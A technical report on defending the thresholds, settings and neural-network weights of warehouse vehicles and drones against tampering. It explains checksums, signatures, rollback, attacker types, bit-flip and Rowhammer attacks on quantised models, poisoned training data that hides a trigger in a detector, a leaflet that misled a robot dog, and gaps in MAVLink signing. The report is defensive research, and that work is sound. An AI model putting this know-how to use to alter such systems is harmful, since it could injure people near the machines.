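# Protecting learned parameters and decision thresholds in deployed autonomous systems against undetected tampering

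## What is being protected, and against whom

Autonomous systems such as warehouse vehicles, drones and driverless cars run programs whose behavior depends on stored numbers. Engineers set some of these numbers, such as a top speed or the score at which an obstacle counts as a person. Millions more are learned parameters in the neural networks that turn camera images into scores. Anyone who can change these numbers can change what the machine does without changing its code. Protecting them means preventing such changes or, where prevention fails, detecting them before they hurt somebody. Most of the tools for this come from ordinary computer security and were designed to protect code files.

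In this report, a parameter is any stored number that affects what the system decides. A threshold is a parameter that the program compares with a measurement or score to choose an action. A weight is one of the numbers that training sets in a neural network.

### How a stored number gates an action

For example, a driverless vehicle might carry pallets around a warehouse at 3 metres per second. Its camera delivers 10 frames a second, so the vehicle travels 30 centimetres between frames. For each frame, the detector, a neural network with 25 million 8-bit weights (25 megabytes), computes a "person" score between 0 and 1 from the pixels. The program applies the brakes if the score is at or above a threshold of 0.60, and otherwise drives on.

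Suppose the score for a person standing in the aisle rises as the vehicle gets closer, reaching 0.60 at 6 metres and 0.90 at 2 metres. The vehicle travels at 3 m/s and its brakes take off 2 m/s every second, so it needs 3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop. With the threshold at 0.60, it starts braking at 6 metres and stops 3.75 metres short of the person. If someone changes the stored 0.60 to 0.90, it starts braking at 2 metres and is still moving at 1 m/s when it reaches the person. No error message appears, and the program is byte for byte the one the engineers tested.

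Changing the weights can also cause the same collision. If the threshold stays at 0.60 but the altered detector scores people 0.30 lower, the brakes again come on at 2 metres. The threshold fits in four bytes, whereas damage to the weights could be in any of 200 million bits.

An attacker could also lower the threshold to 0.05, which would make the vehicle stop for shadows. These stops would cost money, but the warehouse staff would notice them within minutes. A worse change would leave the vehicle behaving normally until someone stepped into the aisle.

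How much a person can tell by looking at a number depends on where it came from. A hand-set parameter is chosen by a person for a stated reason, while a learned parameter comes from fitting to data. The 0.60 is a calibrated threshold, which falls between the two. Engineers ran the trained detector on labelled images, counted how many people it missed and how often it would cause an unnecessary stop at each possible cut-off, and chose a value at which they found both acceptable.

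| | Hand-set | Calibrated | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the example vehicle | Top speed of 3 m/s | "Person" threshold of 0.60 | The detector's weights |
| How many | Dozens, perhaps hundreds | A handful | 25 million |
| Readability | Has a unit and a reason | A plain number, but its meaning depends on the detector | One weight means nothing by itself |
| Origin | A calculation, a rule or a judgement | A choice based on test results | A training algorithm |
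| When it changes | When the site, the load or the rules change | With every new set of weights | With every retraining |

The calibrated threshold is a small piece of data, but it can cause large problems when used with the wrong weights. Retraining can shift the whole scale of scores, so that a threshold of 0.60 lets through people whom the system would have caught with the old weights. The old threshold and the new weights are both genuine, but nobody tested them together. Protection should therefore cover the whole release, meaning the weights, thresholds and settings that engineers tested and approved together.

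### Integrity, authenticity, freshness and tamper-evidence

A value has integrity if it is exactly the one that was approved. Even a foolish threshold of 0.95 has perfect integrity if the right people approved it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the word more broadly in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, where an integrity violation is any deliberate interference that makes a model perform against its intended objectives. With the narrower definition, engineers can use cryptography to get a yes-or-no answer on whether the 25 megabytes in the vehicle match those that were approved. Defences against attacks on a model's behaviour lack an equally firm basis, and NIST acknowledges that people mostly adopt them because they appear to work.

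Authenticity is the property that a value comes from someone entitled to approve it. It isn't always obvious who that is. RFC Editor's *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates*, a reference document on update security for small connected devices, describes a manufacturer's genuine update that removes a feature an owner's safety-critical system depended on. In the warehouse, the maker might issue a genuine update that raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 to reduce needless stops, without the agreement of the site, whose own risk assessment assumed 0.60.

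Freshness means that a value is the one currently approved. An old release's signature stays valid by default, so an attacker who saved last year's copy can send it again, known flaws included. Reinstalling an old, correctly signed release is called a rollback. A document published by the RFC Editor also describes a variant that is harder to block, aimed at devices that have been offline for a long time. For example, the vehicle might spend six months in storage with release 5 while the rest of the fleet moves to release 9. An attacker could then offer it release 7, which has a known flaw. Because release 7 is newer than the installed release, a check that only compares version numbers would accept it.

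Tamper-evidence means that someone can notice a change afterwards, even if nothing prevented it. That may be too late, because the vehicle can keep driving during the detection delay, which is the time between a change and the moment a check reports it. If the check runs every ten seconds, the vehicle can drive up to 30 metres on altered numbers, and if it runs only at start-up, the vehicle can drive on them for the rest of the shift.

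Tampering here means changing an approved value inside the vehicle or on its way there. Several related attacks leave the approved values unchanged, so integrity checks don't detect them. In weight theft, for example, the thief copies the weights, and the vehicle drives as before and passes every check. Theft can still help an attacker tamper later, since, as NIST points out, knowing a model's parameters allows stronger attacks on it.

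Misleading inputs also leave the stored numbers intact. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration by VicOne, a vehicle and robot security firm, at a Taiwanese security conference in 2026. Its researchers had trained a robot dog to take a fighting stance at a picture of a boxer and to make a heart sign at a picture of a smiling woman. When they placed a printed leaflet with phrases about combat readiness in large bold type in front of the picture of the woman, the dog raised its fists. The attack changed none of the weights, so even a perfect integrity check would not have detected it.

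Poisoned training data is the most borderline case of tampering, because the weights in the vehicle are exactly the ones the engineers approved. An attacker adds altered images to the training set, and normal training then produces a detector that misses people wearing, say, a particular yellow vest. The engineers test the detector, find nothing wrong and approve it.

The NIST catalogue has no clear category for attacks that rewrite the weights of a machine already in use. NIST lists control of model parameters among an attacker's capabilities, but ties it mainly to training, to suppliers who pass on a corrupted model, and to federated learning, in which many devices train one model together. It leaves attacks on the platform that runs the model to traditional cybersecurity. If someone rewrites a vehicle's detector after delivery, the attack falls under both machine learning security and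 traditional cybersecurity, and specialists in each field could easily assume that the other is handling it.

### The tools in plain words

A checksum is a short code that anyone can compute from the data without a key. A common kind, the 32-bit CRC, reduces the 25 megabytes to four bytes. If a fault scrambles the file at random, the odds that the CRC still matches are about one in four billion. It gives no protection against a person who tampers deliberately, because whoever changes the weights can run the same public formula and store the new checksum beside them.

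A digest is the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, for instance, turns any input, whether a four-byte threshold or the whole weight file, into 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find other data that produce the same digest. An attacker therefore cannot craft a bad weight file to match the good digest. But if the file and its digest are on the same disk, the attacker can easily replace both, so a digest protects the file only if the reference copy is stored somewhere the attacker cannot write.

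A message authentication code (MAC) depends on a secret key, so only someone who holds the key can compute or check the code. The vehicle must hold the key to check the code, and anyone who extracts the key can produce valid codes for any weights. If the maker put the same key in every vehicle, an attacker who extracts it from one can forge codes for the whole fleet.

A digital signature uses two keys. The maker signs with a private key that stays on its own premises. Each vehicle holds only the matching public key, which checks signatures, so an attacker who reads every byte stored in the vehicle still cannot create one. In the scheme published by the RFC Editor, the signer authenticates a manifest that contains the digest of the much larger file, so one signature covers both.

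All of this checking happens in code, and an attacker may have changed that code too. Every check therefore depends on a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or fixed code that is assumed to be correct. Usually this is start-up code that nobody can rewrite, together with a public key in the same chip. The assumption can be wrong. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models recently found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip. The design has since been patched, but a patch to a hardware design generally does not reach chips already in vehicles.

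Signature methods can also weaken over time. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out how NIST wants users to move from signature methods that a future quantum computer could break to ones that should resist it, and discusses code signing among other uses. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that weeks later Anthropic published a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new signature standards. Anthropic said that the method does not break ML-DSA in practice, but that the company was "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run.

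On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance for operators of the government's most sensitive networks. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency told them to find and remove several unapproved methods, some widely used to sign software. For systems that cannot yet upgrade, it suggested 3,072-bit RSA, a longer-keyed version of an established method, as a stopgap. The NSA does not claim in the guidance that anyone has broken the methods on its list.

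These announcements affect what to buy, but none of them provides a way to forge a signature on the warehouse vehicle's weights. The vehicle may work for ten or fifteen years, and if its maker fixed one signature method in the root of trust, changing the method means replacing the hardware. Otto reports that the NSA's guidance emphasizes being able to replace an algorithm as much as the algorithm's strength.

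### Five attackers, by the access they have

An attacker on the radio or the service link is within Wi-Fi or Bluetooth range, on the maintenance network, or logged in to a cloud account that can send the vehicle commands. Most published robot flaws can be exploited with this access alone. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the first figures from a database that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened in December 2026. Of 1,134 assessed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, 897 were open to attack over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. These are counts of published flaws, not attacks, and the 8 may well understate the hardware flaws because researchers may spend more time on what they can reach remotely. That bias less easily explains why only 127 of the 255 flaws specific to robots had a confirmed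 fix.

Getting onto the link can be very easy. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269*, an entry in a public register of flaws, records that the MiR100 and MiR200 mobile robots came with a wireless access point whose default password was in the manufacturer's manuals. An attacker may also get beyond the link. In 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme got from Bluetooth range to full control of the computer that moves a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid. Unitree has since blocked that route with a fix to its cloud service, as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains.

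An attacker who can only send files can defeat checksums and unsigned digests by sending a forged file with a matching code. The same attacker can defeat a MAC or signature check that ignores freshness by sending an old release. A MAC or signature combined with a sound freshness check stops both attacks. However, the service interface may accept a new threshold as a legitimate setting, and a signature on the release doesn't help if the machine writes that threshold to a file that no signature covers. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in version 5.5.0 of the controller app for Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without logging in and change the robot's sensors.

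Hostile software on the same computer may have been installed by a radio attacker who got further in, or it may have arrived as a logging tool from another supplier. It can wait until the start-up check has verified the 25-megabyte weight file and the program has copied the weights into working memory, then alter the copy a minute later. RFC Editor also lists this gap between time of check and time of use as a threat to updates. Any check that runs only once, at installation or start-up, will miss the change, even if it verifies a signature. With full administrator rights, the hostile software can also read a MAC key from memory or make a run-time checker on the same processor always report success. It still cannot forge a signature. If it alters the weight file on disk, the next start-up check will catch the change, provided that check begins in a root of trust the software cannot rewrite.

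Someone holding the device, perhaps a thief or a repair technician, can open the case, read the storage chip and write to it. The RFC Editor document doesn't cover physical access, so a maker can follow it fully and still be unprotected against this attacker. The attacker can easily recompute checksums and any digests stored next to the data. They can forge a MAC if its key is in ordinary storage. If the public key for a signature check is stored there, they can replace it with their own and sign with the matching private key. Keeping keys and start-up code in fixed hardware makes tampering much harder but not impossible, because an attacker who disturbs the power supply at the right instant can make some chips skip a comparison.

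Physical attacks affect one vehicle at a time unless the vehicles share a secret or a permission. A researcher who extracted the digital certificate from a Shark robot vacuum found that he could use it to command other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. He tested this only on two vacuums he had bought, and the company fixed the flaw in July 2026.

An intruder in the update or training pipeline attacks the maker's own systems, such as the server that trains the detector or the machine that requests signatures. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) names credentials, cloud services and update channels as likely targets. They appeal to attackers because one breach can reach many machines. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access conversations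 from what appeared to be one robot maker's entire active fleet of some 68,000 machines.

If the intruder alters the weights before signing, the maker's own process puts a valid signature on them. RFC Editor gives the example of malware on a developer's computer that waits for someone to create a manifest and then substitutes its own file and digest. Locking the private key inside a hardware module does not prevent this, because a compromised server with permission to use the module can get it to sign anything. On the vehicle, the checksum, digest, MAC and signature checks all pass, both at start-up and at run time, because each compares the altered weights with an approved value that was itself made from them. The remaining ways to catch the change are to test how the detector behaves or to compare the release with a record that the intruder could not reach.

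An insider with signing authority can make a harmful change without breaking in, for example by approving a threshold of 0.90 with a plausible memo about needless stops. The insider can also get past freshness checks by giving an old release a new version number and signing it again. Such changes pass every cryptographic check and any review in which the insider is the only reviewer. A rule that requires two people to approve each change protects against this better than any algorithm. RFC Editor describes devices that install nothing without proof of rights from two separate parties, such as the operator of the device and the operator of its network. If the insider cannot edit the log of who signed what, the signature also provides some evidence of tampering afterwards, because it ties the change to one key and perhaps to one person.

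## Listing the values that gate decisions and the ways they can be changed

Before engineers can protect the numbers that matter in a vehicle, they need to list them. Starting from the vehicle's actions works better than starting from the configuration file, which contains hundreds of numbers that have little to do with safety and omits many that affect it. For each action, an engineer works backwards through the program and writes down every stored number that could cause the action, prevent it or change its timing.

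### Tracing an action back to its numbers

For the warehouse vehicle, the most important action is braking for a person. The last step, the command to the brakes, depends on a stored deceleration of 2 m/s². If someone reduces that to 0.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 9 metres to stop instead of 2.25. It still starts braking 6 metres from the person, so it hits them at about 1.7 m/s. Raising only the top speed, from 3 to 5 m/s, also causes a collision, at 1 m/s, even though the detector, the threshold and the brakes all work as designed.

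One step earlier, the program compares the "person" score with 0.60. A second threshold may set how many frames in a row must reach 0.60 before the brakes come on. Requiring 20 frames instead of one would delay braking by 1.9 seconds, when the vehicle would be 30 centimetres from the person.

Between the score and the camera, the engineer will find several numbers that are easy to miss:

- The label table matches the detector's output numbers to names, for instance 0 to "person" and 1 to "pallet". If someone swaps the two lines, a flawless detector reports people as pallets.
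- Detectors usually draw several boxes around the same object. The program keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other that overlaps it by more than an overlap threshold of, say, 50%. Some programs do this across object types. With the threshold at 1%, such a program would delete a person standing partly in front of a higher-scoring pallet.
- A quantisation scale converts the whole numbers inside the network into ordinary values. Suppose the last layer produces a number from 0 to 100, which the program multiplies by 0.01. If someone changes the scale to 0.0067, a raw 90 becomes 0.603 instead of 0.90. The vehicle then brakes at 2 metres, exactly as if the threshold were 0.90.
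- Before an image enters the network, the program subtracts an average brightness from each pixel and divides by a typical spread. If this normalisation constant for the spread is ten times too large, the detector receives an almost uniformly grey picture.
- The camera chip holds its own settings, such as exposure and frame rate. At one frame every two seconds instead of ten a second, the vehicle travels 6 metres between frames. It could reach a person before the next frame arrives, unless a separate limit on driving without a new frame stops it first.

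For each number, the engineer then records where every copy is. The program may read a setting from a file, keep it in working memory and send it on to a sensor, and an attacker only has to change the copy in use. The engineer also records who is allowed to change the number and all the ways it could be changed.

A simulation can reveal values missing from the list. The engineer changes each entry in the configuration file in turn and checks whether any of the system's actions change. The simulated scenes have to include situations in which each value matters, because an altered braking threshold makes no difference in an empty aisle.

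### Critical numbers outside the weights

Engineers usually quantise a network before installing it, storing its weights as, say, 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantised weights are fairly robust to a bit flip (a change to one stored binary digit) because one flip can't change an 8-bit number by much. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) tested whether the rest of a network's file is equally robust.

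Researchers compiled a small digit-recognising network for an AMD-Xilinx accelerator, a chip design also used in Subaru production cars. They flipped one bit at a time in the compiled file, which had about 47,000 bits, and tested each altered network on the real hardware with 10,000 images. A second computer reset the board whenever it froze. About 64% of the flips had no effect on accuracy. Roughly 21% were serious: 4.5% cut accuracy by at least a fifth, 8.7% crashed the application and 8.1% locked up the system.

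Only 0.33% of the bits were critical in the part of the file that holds weights and biases, compared with between 22% and 35% in the three parts that hold the code for the network's layers. To find out why, Gongye and Fei trained several networks of identical design, compared the compiled files, and found that the compiler had written the quantisation scales into the instructions. In one example, flipping a single bit changed a scale from 134 to 6, and most of the layer's outputs clustered at the two ends of their range. In ResNet-18, a larger photo-recognition network, flipping the top bit of a layer's scale reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing in more than half of the cases.

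The 21% figure would not apply to the warehouse detector, whose 25 megabytes of weights would be far larger than everything else in the file. Many of the damaging flips also caused software crashes, which are less dangerous than an unnoticed loss of accuracy if the vehicle stops when its detector fails. But a large network still has scales, and a check that covers only "the weights" may miss them. A defender can find them as Gongye and Fei did, by compiling versions that differ in known ways and comparing the results.

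Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found a similar weak spot among the parameters themselves. Quantised networks usually keep a few values at higher precision, such as biases, the constants a layer adds to its sums. In their version of ResNet-18, one random bit flip among these values cut accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with a median of zero for a flip among the 8-bit weights. The 8-bit values made up up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the image networks, so random faults rarely hit the higher-precision values, but an attacker can target them. Gongye and Fei saw milder damage from biases, probably because their software stored biases in 8 bits too.

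An attacker does not need to know the weights to do this. Abumandour and colleagues ran a program without special privileges on the same server as the network, and it brought the median accuracy of all ten networks they tested to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. The sensitive values stay in the same place when the owner retrains the network, but there are so few of them that a defender could check them much more often than the rest.

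Some compressed formats concentrate the risk further because they store a short seed from which the program regenerates many weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) compares formats on one weight matrix of the language model Llama-3-8B. A single bit flip changed one weight in the uncompressed version, but in simulations of two seed-based formats it changed 7.3 million weights in one and 16.8 million in the other. An inventory should list any such seed separately.

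A compiler can also turn the whole network into a program that encodes the network's structure in machine instructions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, examined 16 such programs, made from five network designs with the compilers TVM and Glow. They searched the instructions for single bits that could ruin the network if changed, which for the image classifiers meant reducing accuracy to the level of random guessing. They found an average of 16,599 such bits per program, or about 2% of the bits in the code.

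They then attacked nine of the programs on a desktop-class machine using Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. On average, it took 1.4 bit flips to make a network no more accurate than random guessing, and no program crashed. In one case, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 10%. Quantised networks needed barely more, at 1.4 to 1.6 flips. The attacker had to run a program on the same machine and know the network's structure, but not its weights. About half of the vulnerable bits were also vulnerable in programs with the same structure but different weights.

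The experiment imitated a shared server, and strangers have fewer chances to run programs on a vehicle, but the compiled file still needs its own entry in the inventory. TVM puts the weights inside the program, while Glow writes them to a separate file. On a vehicle that uses Glow, checking only the weight file would miss every bit that Chen and colleagues found.

### Numbers in the control software

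Control software can have too many numbers to trace by hand. In *Get Your Cyber-Physical Tests Done! Data-Driven Vulnerability Assessment of Robotic Aerial Vehicles* (2023), Ding, Chan and colleagues counted more than 2,670 configurable parameters in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones. They built a tool called ARES that automates part of the search. It starts with the parameters and measurements in the documentation and flight logs, then adds intermediate variables, which the controller computes and holds in memory between input and output. Statistical analysis of recorded flights narrows the list to variables strongly connected to the drone's movement. A learning algorithm then tries altered values to see which ones cause failures.

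The intermediate variables are the most useful addition. One of them, a scaling factor in the speed controller, multiplies the controller's output, though it looks unimportant compared with a variable like the target roll angle. Ding and colleagues report that altering such variables can push a drone off its route or crash it, and can evade monitors that watch only a few familiar measurements. They assume the attacker already has a lot of access, having broken into one protected region of the controller's memory.

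ARES can't replace the backwards trace, because correlation only finds values that vary in the recorded flights. The warehouse vehicle's threshold stays at 0.60 all day, and if nobody steps into the aisle, nothing in the logs links it to braking, but an engineer reading the program would find it in minutes.

Another group of parameters controls how the drone responds to faults. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane et al., 2026) reconstructs ArduPilot's control loops from its code and describes four routes for manipulation: commands, parameters, sensor readings and the rules for handling faults. ArduPilot detects a crash only if several conditions hold for two seconds, including a lean of at least 15 degrees and an acceleration below 3 m/s². A separate parameter sets how inconsistent the position estimate may become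 before the drone switches to a safer mode. If someone raises it, normal flight looks the same, but the drone tolerates faults for longer.

Konapalli and colleagues report no measured effects for these manipulations and leave the evaluation to future work, so their analysis is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of danger. The warehouse vehicle has similar values, such as how long it may drive without a new camera frame. The engineer should therefore separately trace the switch to the safe state, which for this vehicle means standing still when its own operation can no longer be trusted.

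### The operator link: PX4 and MAVLink

Operators need to adjust many of these parameters, so the link they use is often the easiest way for an attacker to change them. PX4, another open-source autopilot, uses the MAVLink protocol to exchange messages with its ground station. *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 31 March, concerns a weakness that Dolev Aviv of Cyviation reported. MAVLink does not require authentication by default, so anyone who can reach the link can send commands.

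CISA rated the weakness, CVE-2026-1579, at 9.8 out of 10, and NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) shows 9.3 on a newer version of the scale. CISA knew of no public exploitation at the time. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* lists what an attacker within range of an unsecured drone can do: change any flight parameter, run system commands, delete files, replace the mission, or crash the drone.

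PX4 describes the open default as intentional, for development and testing, and leaves drone manufacturers to secure the link. CISA therefore offers no patch and recommends turning on message signing. Its advisory lists only a simulation build of version 1.16.0 as affected, but other versions may well be too, since the cause is a default in the protocol.

Message signing adds a 13-byte code to every message, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. Despite the name, the code is a MAC, not a digital signature, because the same 32-byte secret key creates and checks it. Once a drone has a key, it rejects unsigned commands on all links, including USB, and does not pass them on to other components. It also rejects key changes while armed, meaning ready to fly or flying. An attacker without the key can no longer alter a threshold by radio.

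Several gaps remain:

- A drone without a key accepts the first one that arrives, unsigned, on any link. An attacker who gets there before the owner can install a key and lock the owner out.
- The ground station, the onboard computer and any camera or gimbal that communicates through PX4 all share the key. Any of them can send commands in the name of any other.
- The key is on an SD card. Someone who takes out the card can copy the key, and a drone without the card accepts everything.
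- Messages remain readable, so an eavesdropper can learn the parameters. A few kinds of message, such as the "heartbeat" that announces a device's presence, need no code at all.
- Nobody has audited PX4's implementation, although the protocol itself had an audit when it was drafted.

Restarting a drone may also let an attacker reuse an old command. Each signed message carries a timestamp so that a recorded command can't be sent again later. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* recommends saving the current timestamp at least once a minute. PX4 saves it when someone sets a key and at an orderly shutdown, but most operators pull out the battery instead. After a restart, the saved time may be months old, and an old command to change a parameter might pass as new until the drone gets the correct time from elsewhere.

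In an earlier edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the drone accepted a key only over USB, and a parameter turned signing on or off. Changing that one parameter could therefore remove the protection from all the others. The current design has no such parameter, but it also dropped the USB restriction, which created the race to install the first key. The maker should install a key over a cable before the drone connects to a radio.

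Signing also does not check the values themselves, so a message with a disastrous threshold is still valid if it comes from a ground station that has the key.

### Other ways in

Service ports often bypass the protection on the operator link. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, signing does not apply to USB, so a user can connect that way without the key and erase the key. PX4 warns that an exposed debug port lets someone replace the whole firmware. If the service link is wireless, an attacker doesn't even need a cable, as with the Unitree G1 and Vision 60 flaws described earlier. The inventory should include pairing, setup and maintenance interfaces even if nobody uses them after delivery.

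A sensor's configuration is a less obvious target. *CONFUSENSE*, by Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, describes an attack on the unauthenticated connection between a drone's motion sensor and its flight controller. The attacker must inject a message into this connection, using either a malicious component in the drone or electromagnetic interference from outside. A single message can suspend the sensor or lower its sampling rate, and the new setting persists after the attacker is out of range. The controller may then receive no data, a constant default value, or the last reading repeatedly.

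Erba and colleagues tested five hardware platforms and two autopilot programs. The attack could stall the estimation of the drone's position and orientation, and drones crashed or strayed more than 30 metres from their routes. The anomaly detectors they tested didn't catch it. An integrity check on the autopilot's memory wouldn't catch it either, because the values stored there still match the approved ones. The controller would have to read the settings back from the sensor and compare them with the inventory. That should expose an attacker with only temporary access, although a malicious component on the same wires could fake the reply.

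Storage and working memory can hold different versions of the same value, so the inventory should list them as separate places where it can be changed. The update channel can replace nearly everything at once, including the compiled network and the values the program sends to the sensors.

### A completed inventory for the warehouse vehicle

The table lists the vehicle's main values. Its maker and the warehouse have to agree on the third column, and should do so before choosing any cryptography. An update can change any of these values, so the fourth column lists only the other ways to change them. The collision speeds assume a person standing in the aisle, as before.

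| Value | Where it lives | Who may change it | Ways in | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed, 3 m/s | Settings file, memory | Site safety manager, within the maker's limit | Operator link, service port, storage, memory | At 5 m/s, hits the person at 1 m/s |
| Braking deceleration, 2 m/s² | Settings file, brake controller | Maker | Service port, storage, memory | At 0.5 m/s², hits the person at 1.7 m/s |
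| "Person" threshold, 0.60 | Settings file, memory | Maker and site together | Operator link, service port, storage, memory | At 0.90, hits the person at 1 m/s |
| Frames needed before braking, 1 | Settings file, memory | Maker | Service port, storage, memory | At 20, hits the person at almost full speed |
| Overlap threshold, 50% | Detector settings, memory | Maker, with a new release | Storage, memory | Deletes a person in front of a pallet |
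| Label table | Text file beside the network | Maker, with a new release | Storage, memory | Treats every person as a pallet |
| Normalisation constants | Image-preparation code | Maker, with a new release | Storage, memory | Detector receives a nearly blank picture |
| Quantisation scales and biases | Compiled network, memory | Maker, with a new release | Storage, memory | One flipped bit can ruin the detector |
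| 25 million weights | Weight file, memory | Maker, with a new release | Storage, memory | Detector misses people, perhaps only in certain clothing |
| Network structure | Compiled network, memory | Maker, with a new release | Storage, memory | One flipped bit can ruin the detector |
| Camera frame rate, 10 per second | Camera chip, start-up settings | Maker | Sensor wiring, service port, storage | At one frame every two seconds, may reach the person before the next frame, but only if someone has also raised the limit in the next row |
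| Longest drive without a new frame, 0.5 s | Safety program's settings, memory | Maker | Service port, storage, memory | At 60 s, drives up to 180 metres blind |
| Operator-link key | Storage, memory | Fleet administrator | First setup over an open link, service port, storage, memory | Attacker can change every setting the link reaches |

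## Why a bad threshold can be spotted and a bad weight usually cannot

A person or a program can judge many hand-set values by whether they are reasonable, but can usually judge a weight only by comparing it with an approved copy. An engineer who finds a top speed of 30 m/s in the warehouse vehicle's settings file knows that something is wrong, but couldn't tell by looking at any one of the 25 million weights whether it was the approved one.

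### Four checks on a hand-set value

The simplest check is a permitted range. For example, the maker might let the site choose a top speed between 0.5 and 3 m/s and a "person" threshold between 0.50 and 0.65. The program would then refuse a threshold of 0.90. The limits are stored numbers too, so they have to be kept where the attacker can't change them.

Some values are safe to change in only one direction. The site could lower the top speed on its own, but would need the maker's approval to raise it. An engineer can write such a rule only after finding out how the program uses the number. The stored braking deceleration of 2 m/s² is a command to the brakes, so lowering it is dangerous. If the program used the figure only to predict its stopping distance, lowering it would be safer because the vehicle would brake earlier.

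A program can also check related values against each other. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, the vehicle needs 2.25 metres to stop, plus the 0.3 metres it travels between camera frames. The total of 2.55 metres must be less than the 6 metres at which the detector recognises a person. Changing the top speed to 5 m/s raises the total to 6.75 metres, and changing the deceleration to 0.5 m/s² instead raises it to 9.3 metres. The program would reject either change, even if the new value is within its own permitted range.

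Finally, engineers can write down the reason for each threshold, such as "at 0.60, the detector misses 2.3% of people in the March test images". A reviewer who later finds the threshold set to 0.70 can ask which test supports that value.

A careful attacker can stay within all the limits, for example by choosing 0.65. The formula also has a weakness, because the 6 metres is a measurement of how the detector behaves with a particular threshold and set of weights, not a setting.

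### When the permitted range is wrong

Drone autopilots already check that many settings are within range. *RVFUZZER* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tested how well ArduPilot and PX4 did this. ArduPilot had 247 adjustable control parameters, a narrower group than the 2,670 configurable parameters mentioned earlier.

The testing tool RVFuzzer ran the real autopilot program in a flight simulator, changed one parameter at a time, and checked whether the simulated drone strayed from its mission or failed to follow its own controller. If the drone became unstable, RVFuzzer tried a value closer to the default; otherwise it tried one further away, halving the remaining gap each time until it found the edge of the safe range. In later runs it changed several parameters together and added wind.

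RVFuzzer found 89 validation bugs, 42 in ArduPilot and 47 in PX4, of which 87 were new. In 63 cases the program accepted dangerous values outside the documented range because the range check was missing or faulty. In the other 26, the documented range itself contained values that made the drone unstable. The documentation for one PX4 parameter allowed anything from 0 to 1, but values from 0.1 up, 90% of that range, were unsafe.

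The safe range of a parameter can depend on other parameters and on the weather. With everything else at its default, PX4's maximum pitch rate (how fast the drone may tip forwards or backwards) was safe from 6.7 to 1,800. With two related settings at high values, it was safe only up to about 220. ArduPilot's limit on how far the drone may tilt had no unsafe values in still air, but in strong wind 13% of its documented range was unsafe. Low limits were dangerous in that wind because the drone could not tilt far enough to turn or resist a gust, so a rule that always treated a lower limit as safer would have made things worse.

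Another bug was a programming mistake. ArduPilot was supposed to reject any requested speed below a minimum, but its code checked the current speed instead. A command could therefore set the speed below the minimum, after which the drone rejected every command to speed up. ArduPilot's developers have fixed this.

When the paper came out, developers had confirmed eight of the bugs and fixed seven. Kim and colleagues attribute the slow response to the work of checking each bug across many vehicles and conditions. They simulated one model of quadcopter, and the safe ranges for a heavier drone may well differ.

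The ARES tool of 2023, described earlier, extends the search to the controller's intermediate variables, which a range check on incoming commands cannot protect. Range checks still matter for parameters that arrive as commands, because they limit what an intruder on an unsigned link can do.

For the warehouse vehicle, this means testing settings in combination and verifying documented ranges before relying on them. Still, all of these bugs could be found, because each parameter had a known function and testers could use a simulator to see when it stopped working.

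### Why a weight has no safe range

A weight multiplies one number inside the network, and the next calculation uses the result. Its effect on the "person" score depends on thousands of other weights, and training adjusts them all together without recording a reason for any of them.

Very different weights can also produce exactly the same behaviour. If someone swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, thousands of weights change places and every score stays the same. Conversely, a tiny change can ruin the network. The size of a change in the weights is therefore a poor measure of how much the behaviour changes.

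In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) flipped the sign bits of weights in 48 networks that recognise objects in photographs. Flipping a sign bit turns a weight of 0.4 into −0.4. In many of the networks, even 100,000 random flips had no consistent effect on accuracy. But when the researchers chose which weights to flip, 43 of the 48 networks lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten flips.

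A range check would have been useless here, because a network that may contain 0.4 may usually contain −0.4 as well. The other three checks fail too:

| Check | Top speed (hand-set) | "Person" threshold (calibrated) | One weight (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | 0.5 to 3 m/s | 0.50 to 0.65, for one set of weights | Only a typical spread, which harmful values can share |
| Safe direction | Lower is usually safer | Lower means fewer missed people but more needless stops | Unknown, and may differ from image to image |
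| Consistency with related values | Stopping distance must be less than recognition distance | Must match the scores the weights produce | Depends on thousands of other weights |
| Written reason | A calculation or a site rule | A test result | None |
| What a reviewer can conclude | Whether the value is sensible | Whether it is sensible, given the weights | Only whether it matches the approved copy |

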